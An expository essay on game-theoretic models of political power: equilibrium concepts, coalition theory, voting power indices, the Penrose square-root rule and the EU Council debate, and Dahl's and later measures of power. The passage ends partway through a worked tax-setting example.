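# Game-theoretic models of power and political economy, and the assumptions they need

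## What a game-theoretic model of politics consists of

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. A party deciding whether to join a coalition faces such a situation, as does a general deciding whether to back a coup. The mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Political scientists and economists have since used it to study who holds power under a voting rule, how two sides divide a gain, when large groups act together, and why rulers sometimes give power away.

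Game-theoretic models of politics work by deduction. A theorist describes a simplified political situation, states what the people in it want and know, and works out what they would then do. Anyone who accepts the reasoning but doubts the conclusion has to reject an assumption, so it helps to know what the model assumes.

### The parts of a game

A game is a description of the players, the actions open to them, what they know, the order of moves, and how each player values every outcome. Take a small one. An assembly must send a president a budget, with either mild cuts or deep cuts. If it sends mild cuts, the president signs and the game ends. If it sends deep cuts, she sees the bill and then signs or vetoes it. A veto leaves the country without a budget, which both sides like least. Numbers called payoffs record how each side ranks the three outcomes:

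| Outcome | Assembly | President |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cuts | 2 | 3 |
| Deep cuts, signed | 3 | 1 |
| Deep cuts, vetoed | 0 | 0 |

For now only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing 3 with 300 would change nothing. Their sizes matter once the model includes chance, because players then have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

The rules without the payoffs are called the game form. If a new president has different preferences, the game changes but the game form stays the same. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move. "Veto deep cuts" is therefore a strategy for the president even if the assembly never sends her any.

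A model also specifies what each player knows when they move. In this game, the president sees the bill before she acts, and every player knows all the earlier moves, a condition theorists call perfect information. Two firms that fix their marketing plans in secret, months apart, still count as moving simultaneously, because neither can respond to the other.

### Nash equilibrium

A description of a game does not yet tell anyone what to expect. For that the theorist needs a solution concept, a rule that picks out which outcomes to expect. The standard one comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is the best available against the strategies of the others. In symbols, the strategies s\* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy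 s<sub>i</sub>,

u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>\*, s<sub>−i</sub>\*) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>\*),

where u<sub>i</sub> is player i's payoff and s<sub>−i</sub>\* stands for what everybody else is doing. No one gains by departing alone. Two or more players might well gain by departing together, and the definition leaves that possibility aside.

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example. Its name comes from a story in which the police invite each of two arrested partners to confess and so incriminate the other. A partner cooperates with the other by staying silent and defects by confessing. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

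| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and B's position is the same. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Talking beforehand does not help, since each would still gain by breaking any agreement. Letting B move second, after watching A, does not help either, because B would defect whatever A had done, and A would foresee this and defect too.

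Now lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, because a player who departs from it drops from 3 to 2. Mutual defection remains one. The players now face a problem of trust, with the same structure as the stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

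| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both do better if they hunt stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p for A and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so A should hunt stag only if p is at least 3/4. Two hunters who each think the other is as likely to hunt hare as stag will both hunt hare. Much of politics looks like either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the two call for different policies. Reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs or the rules.

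Some games have no equilibrium in which each player picks a single action. If a fugitive must cross one of several bridges and a pursuer can wait at only one, then whichever bridges they pick, one of them would do better by switching. Players can also choose at random with set probabilities, which Nash called a mixed strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In his proof, each player shifts some probability toward any action that would do better than their current mixture. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of mixtures unchanged. No player has a better action available in that combination, so it is an equilibrium.

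The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but a game may have several. Nash called a game solvable if combining players' strategies from different equilibria always gives an equilibrium. The stag hunt is not solvable in this sense, because it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, but not for one to hunt stag while the other hunts hare.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

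In the budget example, suppose the president announces that she will veto deep cuts, and the assembly believes her and sends mild cuts. This is a Nash equilibrium. The assembly gets 2 and would get 0 if it sent deep cuts and she vetoed them. The president gets 3 and has no reason to change her plan, because she never has to carry out the veto.

But she would not carry out the threat, because with deep cuts on her desk she gets 1 by signing and 0 by vetoing. Nash's definition allows the threat because it requires each plan to be best only against what the other side actually does, and the assembly never sends her deep cuts. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, according to Saylor Academy's *Tackling Multi-person Games*. The strategies must form an equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of it that begins at a later move, so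 every threat and promise would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose.

To find a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a game like this, the theorist starts with the last move. The president would sign deep cuts, so the assembly compares its payoff of 3 from deep cuts with 2 from mild cuts, and sends deep cuts. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the president's formal right of veto gains her nothing in it.

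### Games with binding agreements

Everything so far belongs to non-cooperative game theory, in which players can make promises but nobody enforces them. In cooperative game theory, players can form coalitions and make agreements that, in Nash's phrase, "will be enforced by an umpire", and the theorist asks what each coalition could secure for its members. Despite the name, the players in a cooperative game may be entirely selfish. An enforceable contract would remove the prisoners' dilemma because both prisoners would agree to stay silent and be held to it.

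With three or more players, the cooperative approach has a problem of its own, because the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members, can be empty. Suppose three parties divide 100 ministries by majority vote. If the first two split the ministries 50–50, the third can offer one of those parties 60 and keep 40. For any division, some pair of parties can agree on another that gives both of them more, so the core is empty.

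Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for stability in a set of divisions. Divisions inside their "stable set" cannot beat one another, and every division outside it must lose to at least one inside. The three divisions that split the ministries evenly between two parties form such a set. In any other division, at least two parties hold fewer than 50 ministries, and both would gain by splitting the ministries evenly between themselves. Moving from one even split to another helps only one party, which is not a majority. The solution narrows the possible outcomes but doesn't determine which party gets nothing.

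Nash proposed connecting cooperative and non-cooperative game theory by writing the negotiation itself into the model, with offers and threats as moves in a larger non-cooperative game. The difficulty is then finding a convincing account of how the negotiation runs, and different accounts can lead to different winners.

### Four kinds of assumption

The budget game depends on four kinds of assumption, and changing any one of them can change who gets the budget they want. An assumption is critical if replacing it with an equally plausible one would change the conclusion.

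One kind concerns who the players are and what they can do. The president in the example cannot commit herself in advance. If she could first make a veto automatic, the assembly would send mild cuts. The modeler also chooses how many players there are. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a Science of Politics*, reports an example that the political theorist Peter Ordeshook used in 1980. One seller faces two buyers, who can reasonably be described either as acting separately or as a cartel that bargains as one. If they act separately, the seller gets the whole gain from trade in the core. If they form a cartel, every efficient division of the gain is in the core.

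Payoffs represent what the players are assumed to want. Suppose the president's supporters would reward her for standing firm, so that a veto is worth 2 to her instead of 0, and nothing else changes. She would then veto deep cuts, the assembly would foresee this, and the only subgame-perfect equilibrium would have mild cuts. Changing this one payoff reverses the conclusion about who prevails. An analyst who wants to predict a real budget fight therefore needs evidence about that payoff, which is harder to get than the text of the constitution.

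Payoffs cover whatever a player cares about, so players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints who each want to feed the children of a different city and still face a prisoner's dilemma. Scholars have long disagreed about what the payoff numbers represent. Many economists treat them as a summary of how an agent consistently chooses, which makes "players maximize their payoffs" true by definition, so no observation could refute it. Others use the theory to explain how people reason, which requires the numbers to match something in the people.

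A model separately specifies what players know and how well they reason. Suppose the assembly does not know whether the president values a veto at 0 or at 2, and puts probability q on 2. If we now treat the payoffs as quantities and not just rankings, deep cuts give the assembly an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) and mild cuts give it 2, so it sends mild cuts whenever q is above one third. A president who would sign deep cuts can therefore get the mild cuts she prefers, because the assembly is unsure whether she would veto.

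Reasoning backward from the end also assumes that players expect one another to reason well, which creates a puzzle in longer games. A player may have to plan for a position that the game could reach only if her opponent had already acted irrationally, while assuming that the opponent will be rational from then on. Selten's answer was to allow a small chance that any player makes a move by mistake. Epistemic game theory, which Pacuit and Roy (2025) survey in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, studies how such assumptions about beliefs and rationality affect choices. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to examine these assumptions. People in prisoner's dilemmas designed as one-off encounters tend to cooperate at first and learn to defect only after several rounds. The encyclopedia attributes this to habits from everyday dealings, where people usually meet the same people again.

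Last comes the solution concept, along with any rule for choosing among several equilibria. In the original budget game Nash equilibrium allows both mild and deep cuts, and subgame perfection leaves only deep cuts. Other cases are less clear. The encyclopedia discusses this game by the economist David Kreps:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 10, 0 | 5, 2 |
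| **Row plays down** | 10, 1 | 2, 0 |

Up and right form one equilibrium, and down and left form another. Up is never worse for Row than down and is sometimes better, so a cautious theorist might rule out down. Column would then play right, and Row would get 5 instead of the 10 from the other equilibrium. Theorists have proposed many such rules for discarding equilibria, and different rules can give different results. Nash gave an example with two equilibria, each better for a different player, and remarked that in empirical tests play tended toward one of them, a tendency his definition did not explain.

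### How the tools entered political science

Von Neumann's first result, in 1928, concerned two players with directly opposed interests. The 1944 book dealt mostly with larger games and the coalitions that form in them. Economists took up its treatment of choice under risk and largely ignored the rest. Damiani explains in *Theory of Games and Formal Political Theory* that they saw no use for a theory of coalitions, because real situations seldom matched a fully specified game and the theory was hard to use for advice or prediction. Game theory remained marginal in economics until about 1980.

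It found an advocate in political science sooner. William Riker, a traditionally trained American political scientist, coined the label "positive political theory" in the late 1950s for the deductive study of how politics works rather than how it should work. His book *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) used the cooperative theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern to argue for a "size principle", which holds that politicians build coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning when one side's gain is another's loss. Damiani judges the mathematics flawed. Riker's institutional work may have mattered more. Damiani describes in *The Development of Positive Political Theory* how he built a graduate programme at the University of Rochester whose students spread the approach. The university had a large endowment from the owner of Xerox and an economics department already committed to formal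 theory.

Riker wanted political science to make predictions like those of price theory, but he came to doubt that it could. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed that when policy has several dimensions, majority voting almost always cycles, much as it does when three parties divide ministries. In 1980 Riker concluded that political outcomes are unpredictable in the long run. Ordeshook replied that Riker had misread economics, because the stability of markets is also a property of the models and economists cannot forecast particular prices either. By then political theorists were turning to non-cooperative models, in which the order of moves and the rules of procedure often produce an equilibrium where open coalition-building does not.

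Economists adopted the same non-cooperative tools at about the same time, as their enthusiasm for older models of whole markets faded. Political scientists modelling legislatures and economists modelling industries now shared a technique. In 1994 the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro charged that formal theorists in their discipline were refining methods instead of explaining events, and that few of their claims had survived testing. The number of game-theoretic articles in the discipline's leading journal seems to have peaked in that decade. Damiani gives the criticism as one explanation for the decline, and describes how economists absorbed much of the technical work under the name "political economy". The timing fits, but a count of articles cannot separate the effect of the criticism from that of economists' growing interest in the same models. Ordeshook saw the move as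 a reunion, since economists had once studied politics and markets together and had dropped politics to make their theories easier to build.

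## Power under a voting rule

A voter's share of the votes can be a poor measure of their power. Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs 51 percent to pass. A can pass a proposal with the support of either B or C, but B and C together have only 50 percent. B therefore has no more power to pass a proposal than C, despite having 49 times as many votes.

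Theorists have proposed many formulas, called power indices, that assign each voter a number based only on the voting rule. The two most widely used produce different numbers even for this small company.

### Two ways of counting

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, drew on cooperative game theory. Imagine that voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The voter whose arrival brings the total up to the quota is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which that voter is pivotal. Three shareholders can join in six orders:

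| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four orders out of six, so the index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

Lionel Penrose published the other measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter's choice decides the outcome when all the other voters toss fair coins. B and C can vote in four equally likely ways, and A's vote matters in all of them except the one where both vote no. B's vote matters only if A votes yes and C votes no, and likewise for C with B's and C's roles swapped. The measure is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. These numbers add up to more than 1 because several voters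 can be decisive at once. Many authors divide each number by the total, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The results are easier to compare with vote shares, but they are no longer probabilities of being decisive.

In general, let v(S) be 1 if a set S of yes-voters is large enough to win and 0 if it is not. With n voters in all and s voters in S, the formulas for voter i are

Penrose–Banzhaf: Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / 2<sup>n−1</sup>

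Shapley–Shubik: Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] × s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

where both sums run over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket equals 1 when i turns a losing side into a winning one. The Penrose–Banzhaf formula counts all such cases equally, while the Shapley–Shubik formula gives more weight to those in which S is very small or very large.

Under coin-toss voting, a voter's chance of getting the result they voted for is one half plus half their Penrose–Banzhaf measure (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*). A gets its way 7/8 of the time, and B and C 5/8 of the time. A voter with no power would still be on the winning side half the time, by luck.

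A member can have votes but no power. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives the example of four representatives with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes who decide by majority, so a proposal needs 15 of the 29 votes. Any two of the first three have enough (even 9 and 6 make 15), but the largest and the fourth together have only 14. The fourth member's votes therefore never matter, and the other three have equal power. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would describe the same rule.

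From 1958 until its first enlargement in 1973, the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg could never tip the balance on decisions that needed 12 votes, because the others would have had to supply exactly 11 and they all had even numbers of votes. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, found a similar result for eight countries that jointly elect a director of the International Monetary Fund. In a majority vote within the group, Spain, Mexico and Venezuela would have equal power, and the five Central American members would have none. These findings follow from arithmetic alone, so they hold whichever index one prefers and however the voters behave. Measuring how much power the other voters have requires assumptions about behavior.

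### Influence and prizes

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue that the two formulas are based on different ideas of power. Influence power, or I-power, is a voter's chance of affecting whether a proposal passes. Prize power, or P-power, is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides.

I-power fits a vote on a policy such as banning a pesticide. The ban will apply to everybody, however they voted, so voters who care about policy can judge the proposal on its merits. They don't need to make deals with one another, and the ballot can be secret. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure follows from these assumptions if we also assume that we know nothing about future proposals, so that each voter is equally likely to favor or oppose one, independently of the others.

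P-power fits a vote on who gets the ministries in a new government. Only the winners receive anything, so voters mainly want to be on the winning side. They have to bargain over the shares, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. A secret ballot would not work, because nobody could prove that they had earned a share. P-power makes sense only as a fraction of a whole, whereas I-power is a probability that means something by itself. If the winners among the three shareholders had 60 million to divide, the Shapley–Shubik index would put the three shareholders' expected shares at 40, 10 and 10 million.

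It is less clear why the money should follow the random orderings. Felsenthal and Machover do not believe that coalitions form this way, and they point out that Shapley and Shubik themselves called the orderings "just a convenient conceptual device". They think only general conditions on a power index can justify the formula. The usual conditions say that relabeling the voters changes nothing, that a voter who never matters gets zero, and that a voter's power under two rules adds up to the same total as their power under two combined rules, one that passes a proposal only if both original rules would and one that passes it if either would. If the voters' power must also sum to 1, only the Shapley–Shubik index meets the conditions. If it must instead sum to the total of the voters' chances of being decisive, only the Penrose–Banzhaf measure does. These conditions do not describe how anyone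 bargains, and Felsenthal and Machover accept that no measure of P-power commands general agreement.

Napel takes a more favorable view of the orderings, which he interprets as voters joining in order of their enthusiasm for a proposal. The pivotal voter is then the least enthusiastic one whose support is needed, and so is best placed to demand changes to the details. On this reading, the Shapley–Shubik index measures influence over a proposal's content, and there need not be a prize to divide. Napel recommends it where proposals respond to the voters' wishes along a scale such as left to right, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure where an outsider puts a fixed proposal to a yes-or-no vote. For votes on how to split a sum of money, he recommends neither and prefers a solution concept derived from models of legislative bargaining. The two indices therefore correspond less closely to the two ideas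 of power than Felsenthal and Machover suggest, though their warning against confusing the ideas still stands.

### The square-root rule

Penrose devised his measure to work out how many votes each delegate to an international assembly should have when the countries they represent differ in size. Suppose each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. A citizen then affects the result only if their vote decides the majority at home and their country's votes decide the outcome in the assembly. If everyone votes by independent coin toss, these two events are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

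Take a country with an odd number n of voters. One citizen's vote is decisive at home only if the other n − 1 split evenly. The number of ways to choose half of them, divided by the number of ways they can all vote, is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2<sup>n−1</sup> ≈ √(2 / (πn)),

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. With 10,001 voters the chance is about 0.8 percent, and with 1,000,001 it is about 0.08 percent. A hundred times as many voters makes each vote only ten times less likely to be decisive, because the gap between heads and tails typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

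If voters choose independently and are equally likely to vote either way, a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote in a country of n voters is roughly proportional to 1/√n. For citizens of all countries to have equal influence, a country's power in the assembly should therefore be proportional to √n. When an assembly has many members and none dominates, power is roughly proportional to votes, so votes should also be proportional to √n. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. Banzhaf used the same reasoning in 1968 to argue that the American Electoral College, which gives states votes roughly in line with population, favors citizens of large states.

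The argument requires elections in large places to be extremely close. With a million coin-tossing voters, the winning margin would typically be around a tenth of a percentage point. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked whether real elections are this close. They started from a formula that does not assume coin tosses. Among n voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is about p(½)/n, where p(½) is the probability density of the vote share at one half, or roughly how likely a near-even result is. Coin tossing makes p(½) grow in proportion to √n, which gives the square-root rule. If large electorates are no more prone to close results than small ones, p(½) stays the same and the chance falls as 1/n.

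They therefore looked at how the winning margin, as a share of the vote, changes with the number of voters. The coin-toss model predicts that it shrinks as n<sup>−0.5</sup>. In state results for American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. They did the same for both chambers of American state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998, leaving out races in which the loser got under 10 percent. In every case the exponent was nearer to 0 than to −0.5. If −0.1 is used as a rough summary, the chance of a decisive vote falls as n<sup>−0.9</sup>, much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

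Gelman and colleagues ran a simulation that helps to show why. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted every year's results so that the country split evenly, and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. This removed the effect of anything that moves a whole state, region or nation in the same direction. The exponent came out at −0.494, very close to the −0.5 that the coin-toss model predicts. Real voters in the same place read the same news and live through the same recessions and scandals, so their votes tend to move together. California cast 38 times as many votes as Vermont in 2000, but its result varies more than the average of 38 independent Vermonts would.

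This makes a large difference to fair weights. If one country has a hundred times the population of another, the square-root rule gives it 10 times as many votes, the n<sup>0.9</sup> pattern would give it about 63 times as many, and proportionality gives it 100 times as many. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair" and that square-root weights give people in large countries too little voting power. They stop short of recommending n<sup>0.9</sup> weights, which fit their data better but are harder to explain.

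None of the roughly 20,000 contested races for the US House in a century ended in a tie, so the estimates of how often a single vote is decisive extrapolate from margins. That seems a modest step, because about 500 of those races were decided by fewer than a thousand votes. A bigger limitation in applying the result to Europe is that the data cover voting within countries, so we can't use them to tell whether governments vote independently of one another when they meet.

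Defenders of the coin-toss model say they never meant it to describe voters. Leech counts every combination of votes equally because each member has the right to vote either way. He would not want a constitution to give France fewer votes because it often sides with Germany. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should not depend on who currently agrees with whom, but they argue that one can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, one can assume that neighbors tend to vote alike without assuming which way they vote or favoring any country. The probability that one of n voters is decisive can then fall as 1/√n, 1/n or anything between.

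This seems to me the better argument, and later theory supports it. Napel reports a model in which citizens choose from a range of policies, opinions are correlated within countries but not between them, and each delegate takes the position of the median voter at home. In a country of n citizens, each has a 1/n chance of being that median voter, so equal influence requires the country's Shapley–Shubik index to be proportional to its population. The square-root rule is a correct theorem about independent voters, but the argument that it is fair depends on voters being independent.

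### The dispute over the European Union

Power indices have been tested mainly on the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU law, and political scientists have criticized them most strongly there. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, objected that the indices ignore what governments want. In their example, seven governments have one vote each and a proposal needs five votes to pass. Both indices give every government 1/7. The governments are numbered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never pass a proposal without 5, because any change that suits both 4 and 6 also suits 5. Only three of the 21 possible groups of five have no gaps: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Counting how often each government appears in these three groups gives 3/15 to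 each of the middle three governments, 2/15 each to 2 and 6, and 1/15 each to 1 and 7.

Felsenthal and Machover found a flaw in this. If each government votes for whichever is closer to its own position, the proposal or the status quo, then the no-voters cannot have a gap between them either. That rules out the group from 2 to 6, because it would leave the two extremes voting no together. Counting again with the two remaining groups gives 2/10 to each of the three middle governments and 1/10 to each of the rest. The middle governments still get the largest shares, so the original objection still applies.

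Their main reply is that a constitution should ignore such facts. Governments and their alliances change, and Britain and Spain might disagree on fishing but agree on something else. Someone choosing voting weights for decades ahead should therefore work without knowing who will want what, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Explaining a particular decision, however, requires taking preferences into account. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, likewise regard both constitutional design and the explanation of particular decisions as legitimate subjects, and agree with the critics that voting weights alone cannot explain actual EU decisions.

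The veil does not settle which index to use. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, argued that treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how one divides them up, and complained of "hidden assumptions" in the formulas. If each of the three shareholders votes yes independently with probability one half, A's chance of being decisive is 3/4. Suppose instead that proposals vary in appeal, so that everyone votes yes with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A's chance is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)², which is 2/3, and B's is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. These are their Shapley–Shubik indices. Both calculations treat the shareholders alike and assume nothing about their particular interests.

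Another exchange concerned a bloc of Mediterranean countries in the 15-member Council. Earlier researchers had calculated that the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf shares of Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal added up to 0.322, but that the four would hold only 0.247 if they always voted together. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why any government would join a bloc that reduced its power. Felsenthal and Machover answered that this would be a good question if the figures measured shares of a prize, but they measured influence, and normalizing them hid how the bloc's influence changed. In absolute terms, the bloc would have a 0.355 chance of being decisive, while the four countries' separate chances add up to 0.325. The bloc's share falls because other countries' chances of being decisive also rise, which need not bother its members. Felsenthal and Machover also warned against reading much into the 0.325,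 since several of the four can be decisive in the same vote and the sum counts that vote more than once.

The same trap awaits readers of current figures. Since 2014, a proposal in the Council has generally needed the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. A proposal also passes if no more than three states withhold support. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated both indices for the present 27 members, leaving out the three-state exception because it hardly affects the results:

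| Country | Share of population (%) | Penrose–Banzhaf, normalized (%) | Shapley–Shubik (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81 | 12.21 | 18.14 |
| Poland | 8.20 | 6.21 | 6.64 |
| Austria | 2.03 | 2.76 | 2.21 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 1.74 | 0.83 |

Germany has more than 150 times Malta's population. Under the square-root rule, its Penrose–Banzhaf measure should be about 12 times Malta's, but it is only 7 times as large. Under Napel's model, its Shapley–Shubik index should be more than 150 times Malta's, but it is only 22 times as large. Germans are underrepresented relative to the Maltese by either standard, but the shortfall is much larger under Napel's model.

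If France and Germany always voted together, their combined Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 31.7 to 41.1 percent, while their combined normalized Penrose–Banzhaf share would fall from 22.3 to 18.4 percent. The share would fall only because the other voters' total would rise, not because the pair would lose influence. When any two voters merge, their absolute Penrose–Banzhaf measure as a pair equals the sum of their separate measures.

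The indices can even disagree about who is stronger. Kovács and colleagues found that a bloc of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia would rank above Germany on the Penrose–Banzhaf index and below it on the Shapley–Shubik index. In the EU Council, the bloc would bring four states with 14 percent of the population to a coalition, and Germany would bring one state with 19 percent, so which is more useful depends on whether the coalition is short of states or population. This disagreement cannot occur under a rule that uses a single list of weights. Ley and Merkert (2026) showed in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* that describing the Council's rule exactly, for the 28 members and populations of 2014, takes eight lists of weights, each with its own quota, and a proposal must meet all eight quotas.

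Enlarging the EU would shift voting power in ways that are hard to guess from population alone. Kovács and colleagues calculate that if six Western Balkan countries joined, the EU's population would grow by only 3.9 percent, but the number of states needed to pass a proposal would rise from 15 to 19. The smallest current members would gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia then joined too, every current member would have less power than today, and Ukraine would rank fifth in power.

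All these figures describe a vote on a proposal that has already been made. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, also objected that the indices cannot capture the power to set the agenda, which EU procedures divide among the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The veil of ignorance does not answer this objection, because the treaties specify who may propose and amend, just as they specify the voting rule. Felsenthal and Machover reply that one can combine several voting bodies into one larger voting game. The combined game shows whose consent a law needs, but not what anyone gains by moving first. In the budget game of the previous section, a budget needs the consent of both the assembly and the president, so they have equal power on either index. Yet the assembly gets the deep cuts it wants, because it makes the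 proposal and the president would rather sign than veto.

How much this matters for the Council depends on the Commission, which drafts the proposals. In 2011, Napel and Widgrén compared the indices with a model that includes the Commission's proposals and the governments' responses. Kovács and colleagues report that both methods gave the governments much the same relative power, provided that the Commission's policy aims vary in the same way as the governments'. An index of votes in the Council still cannot measure the Commission's own power, because the Commission has no vote there.

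## Power as influence over outcomes

Voting indices cannot measure power that doesn't involve voting, such as a traffic policeman's. Discussions of power in general still usually begin with the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do".

In Dahl's definition, one person has power over another only by getting them to do something they would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them if they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off the road they were following does. Dahl measured the amount of power as the difference between the probability of an action with the attempt to influence it and the probability without. Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain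 book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The figure is negative if the attempt makes the action less likely, as when a father asks his son to stay and mow the lawn and the request drives the son to go swimming instead.

Dahl doubted that such figures could rank powerful people in general. He could make ten students attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Deciding who was more powerful would require weighing the number of people, the kind of act and the change in probability against one another, and he knew no way to do this that wasn't arbitrary.

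In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, John Harsanyi (1962) argued that a measure of power must also include what A gives up to exert power and what B would give up by refusing. If failing the student would mean a month of appeals, the professor has less useful power than a colleague who could get the same result just by asking. A student who would lose a scholarship by refusing is under more pressure than one who could drop the course. In *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations*, Harsanyi extended the approach to groups whose members all have some power over one another.

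### Power and luck

People can get what they want without having any power. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) gives the examples of a slave with a kind master and a citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority. Both may be satisfied, but neither could have obtained a different outcome. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, meaning success that a person owes to others.

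Keith Dowding made the distinction between power and luck central to his book *Rational Choice and Political Power*. He added that luck can be systematic, because some groups regularly get what they want without having to act. Business owners, for example, benefit when a government pursues economic growth for its own reasons. To show that business owners have power, one has to show that policy would have been different if they had wanted something else.

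Dowding also used bargaining models, including Harsanyi's, to explain the power of groups. He accepted that nobody could put real numbers on Harsanyi's variables, but valued the model because it clarifies what an analyst should take into account. In later work, he described formal models as sets of statements that generate testable predictions. A model whose variables nobody can measure does badly by that standard, so his earlier, more modest view is a better defense of his use of bargaining models.

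### Changing one player's preferences

Dahl later revised his definition. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, reports that from 1976 Dahl treated A's preferences as the cause of the change in B's behavior. The revision makes it easier to include cases in which B gives way before A acts. For instance, if an assembly gives way because it expects the president's veto, the president doesn't have to use it.

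Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, turn this idea into a number. They replace one player's preferences with those of another player, work out the new equilibrium, and ask how much worse it is by the first player's original preferences. They then divide by the loss she would suffer if the outcome had depended on her preferences alone. For player n, the measure is the average of

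[v<sub>n</sub>(actual preferences) − v<sub>n</sub>(n has m's preferences)] / [v<sub>n</sub>(everyone has n's preferences) − v<sub>n</sub>(everyone has m's preferences)]

over the other players m whose preferences differ from n's. Here v<sub>n</sub> is always n's payoff according to her original preferences.

Suppose a council of three sets a local tax at a whole number from 0 to 10 percent. Each member names a rate, and the middle rate becomes law. Ana wants 0, Ben wants 6 and Cleo wants 10, and each member's payoff falls by 1 for each percentage point between the tax and their favorite rate. If all three name their favorite rates, the tax is 6 percent.

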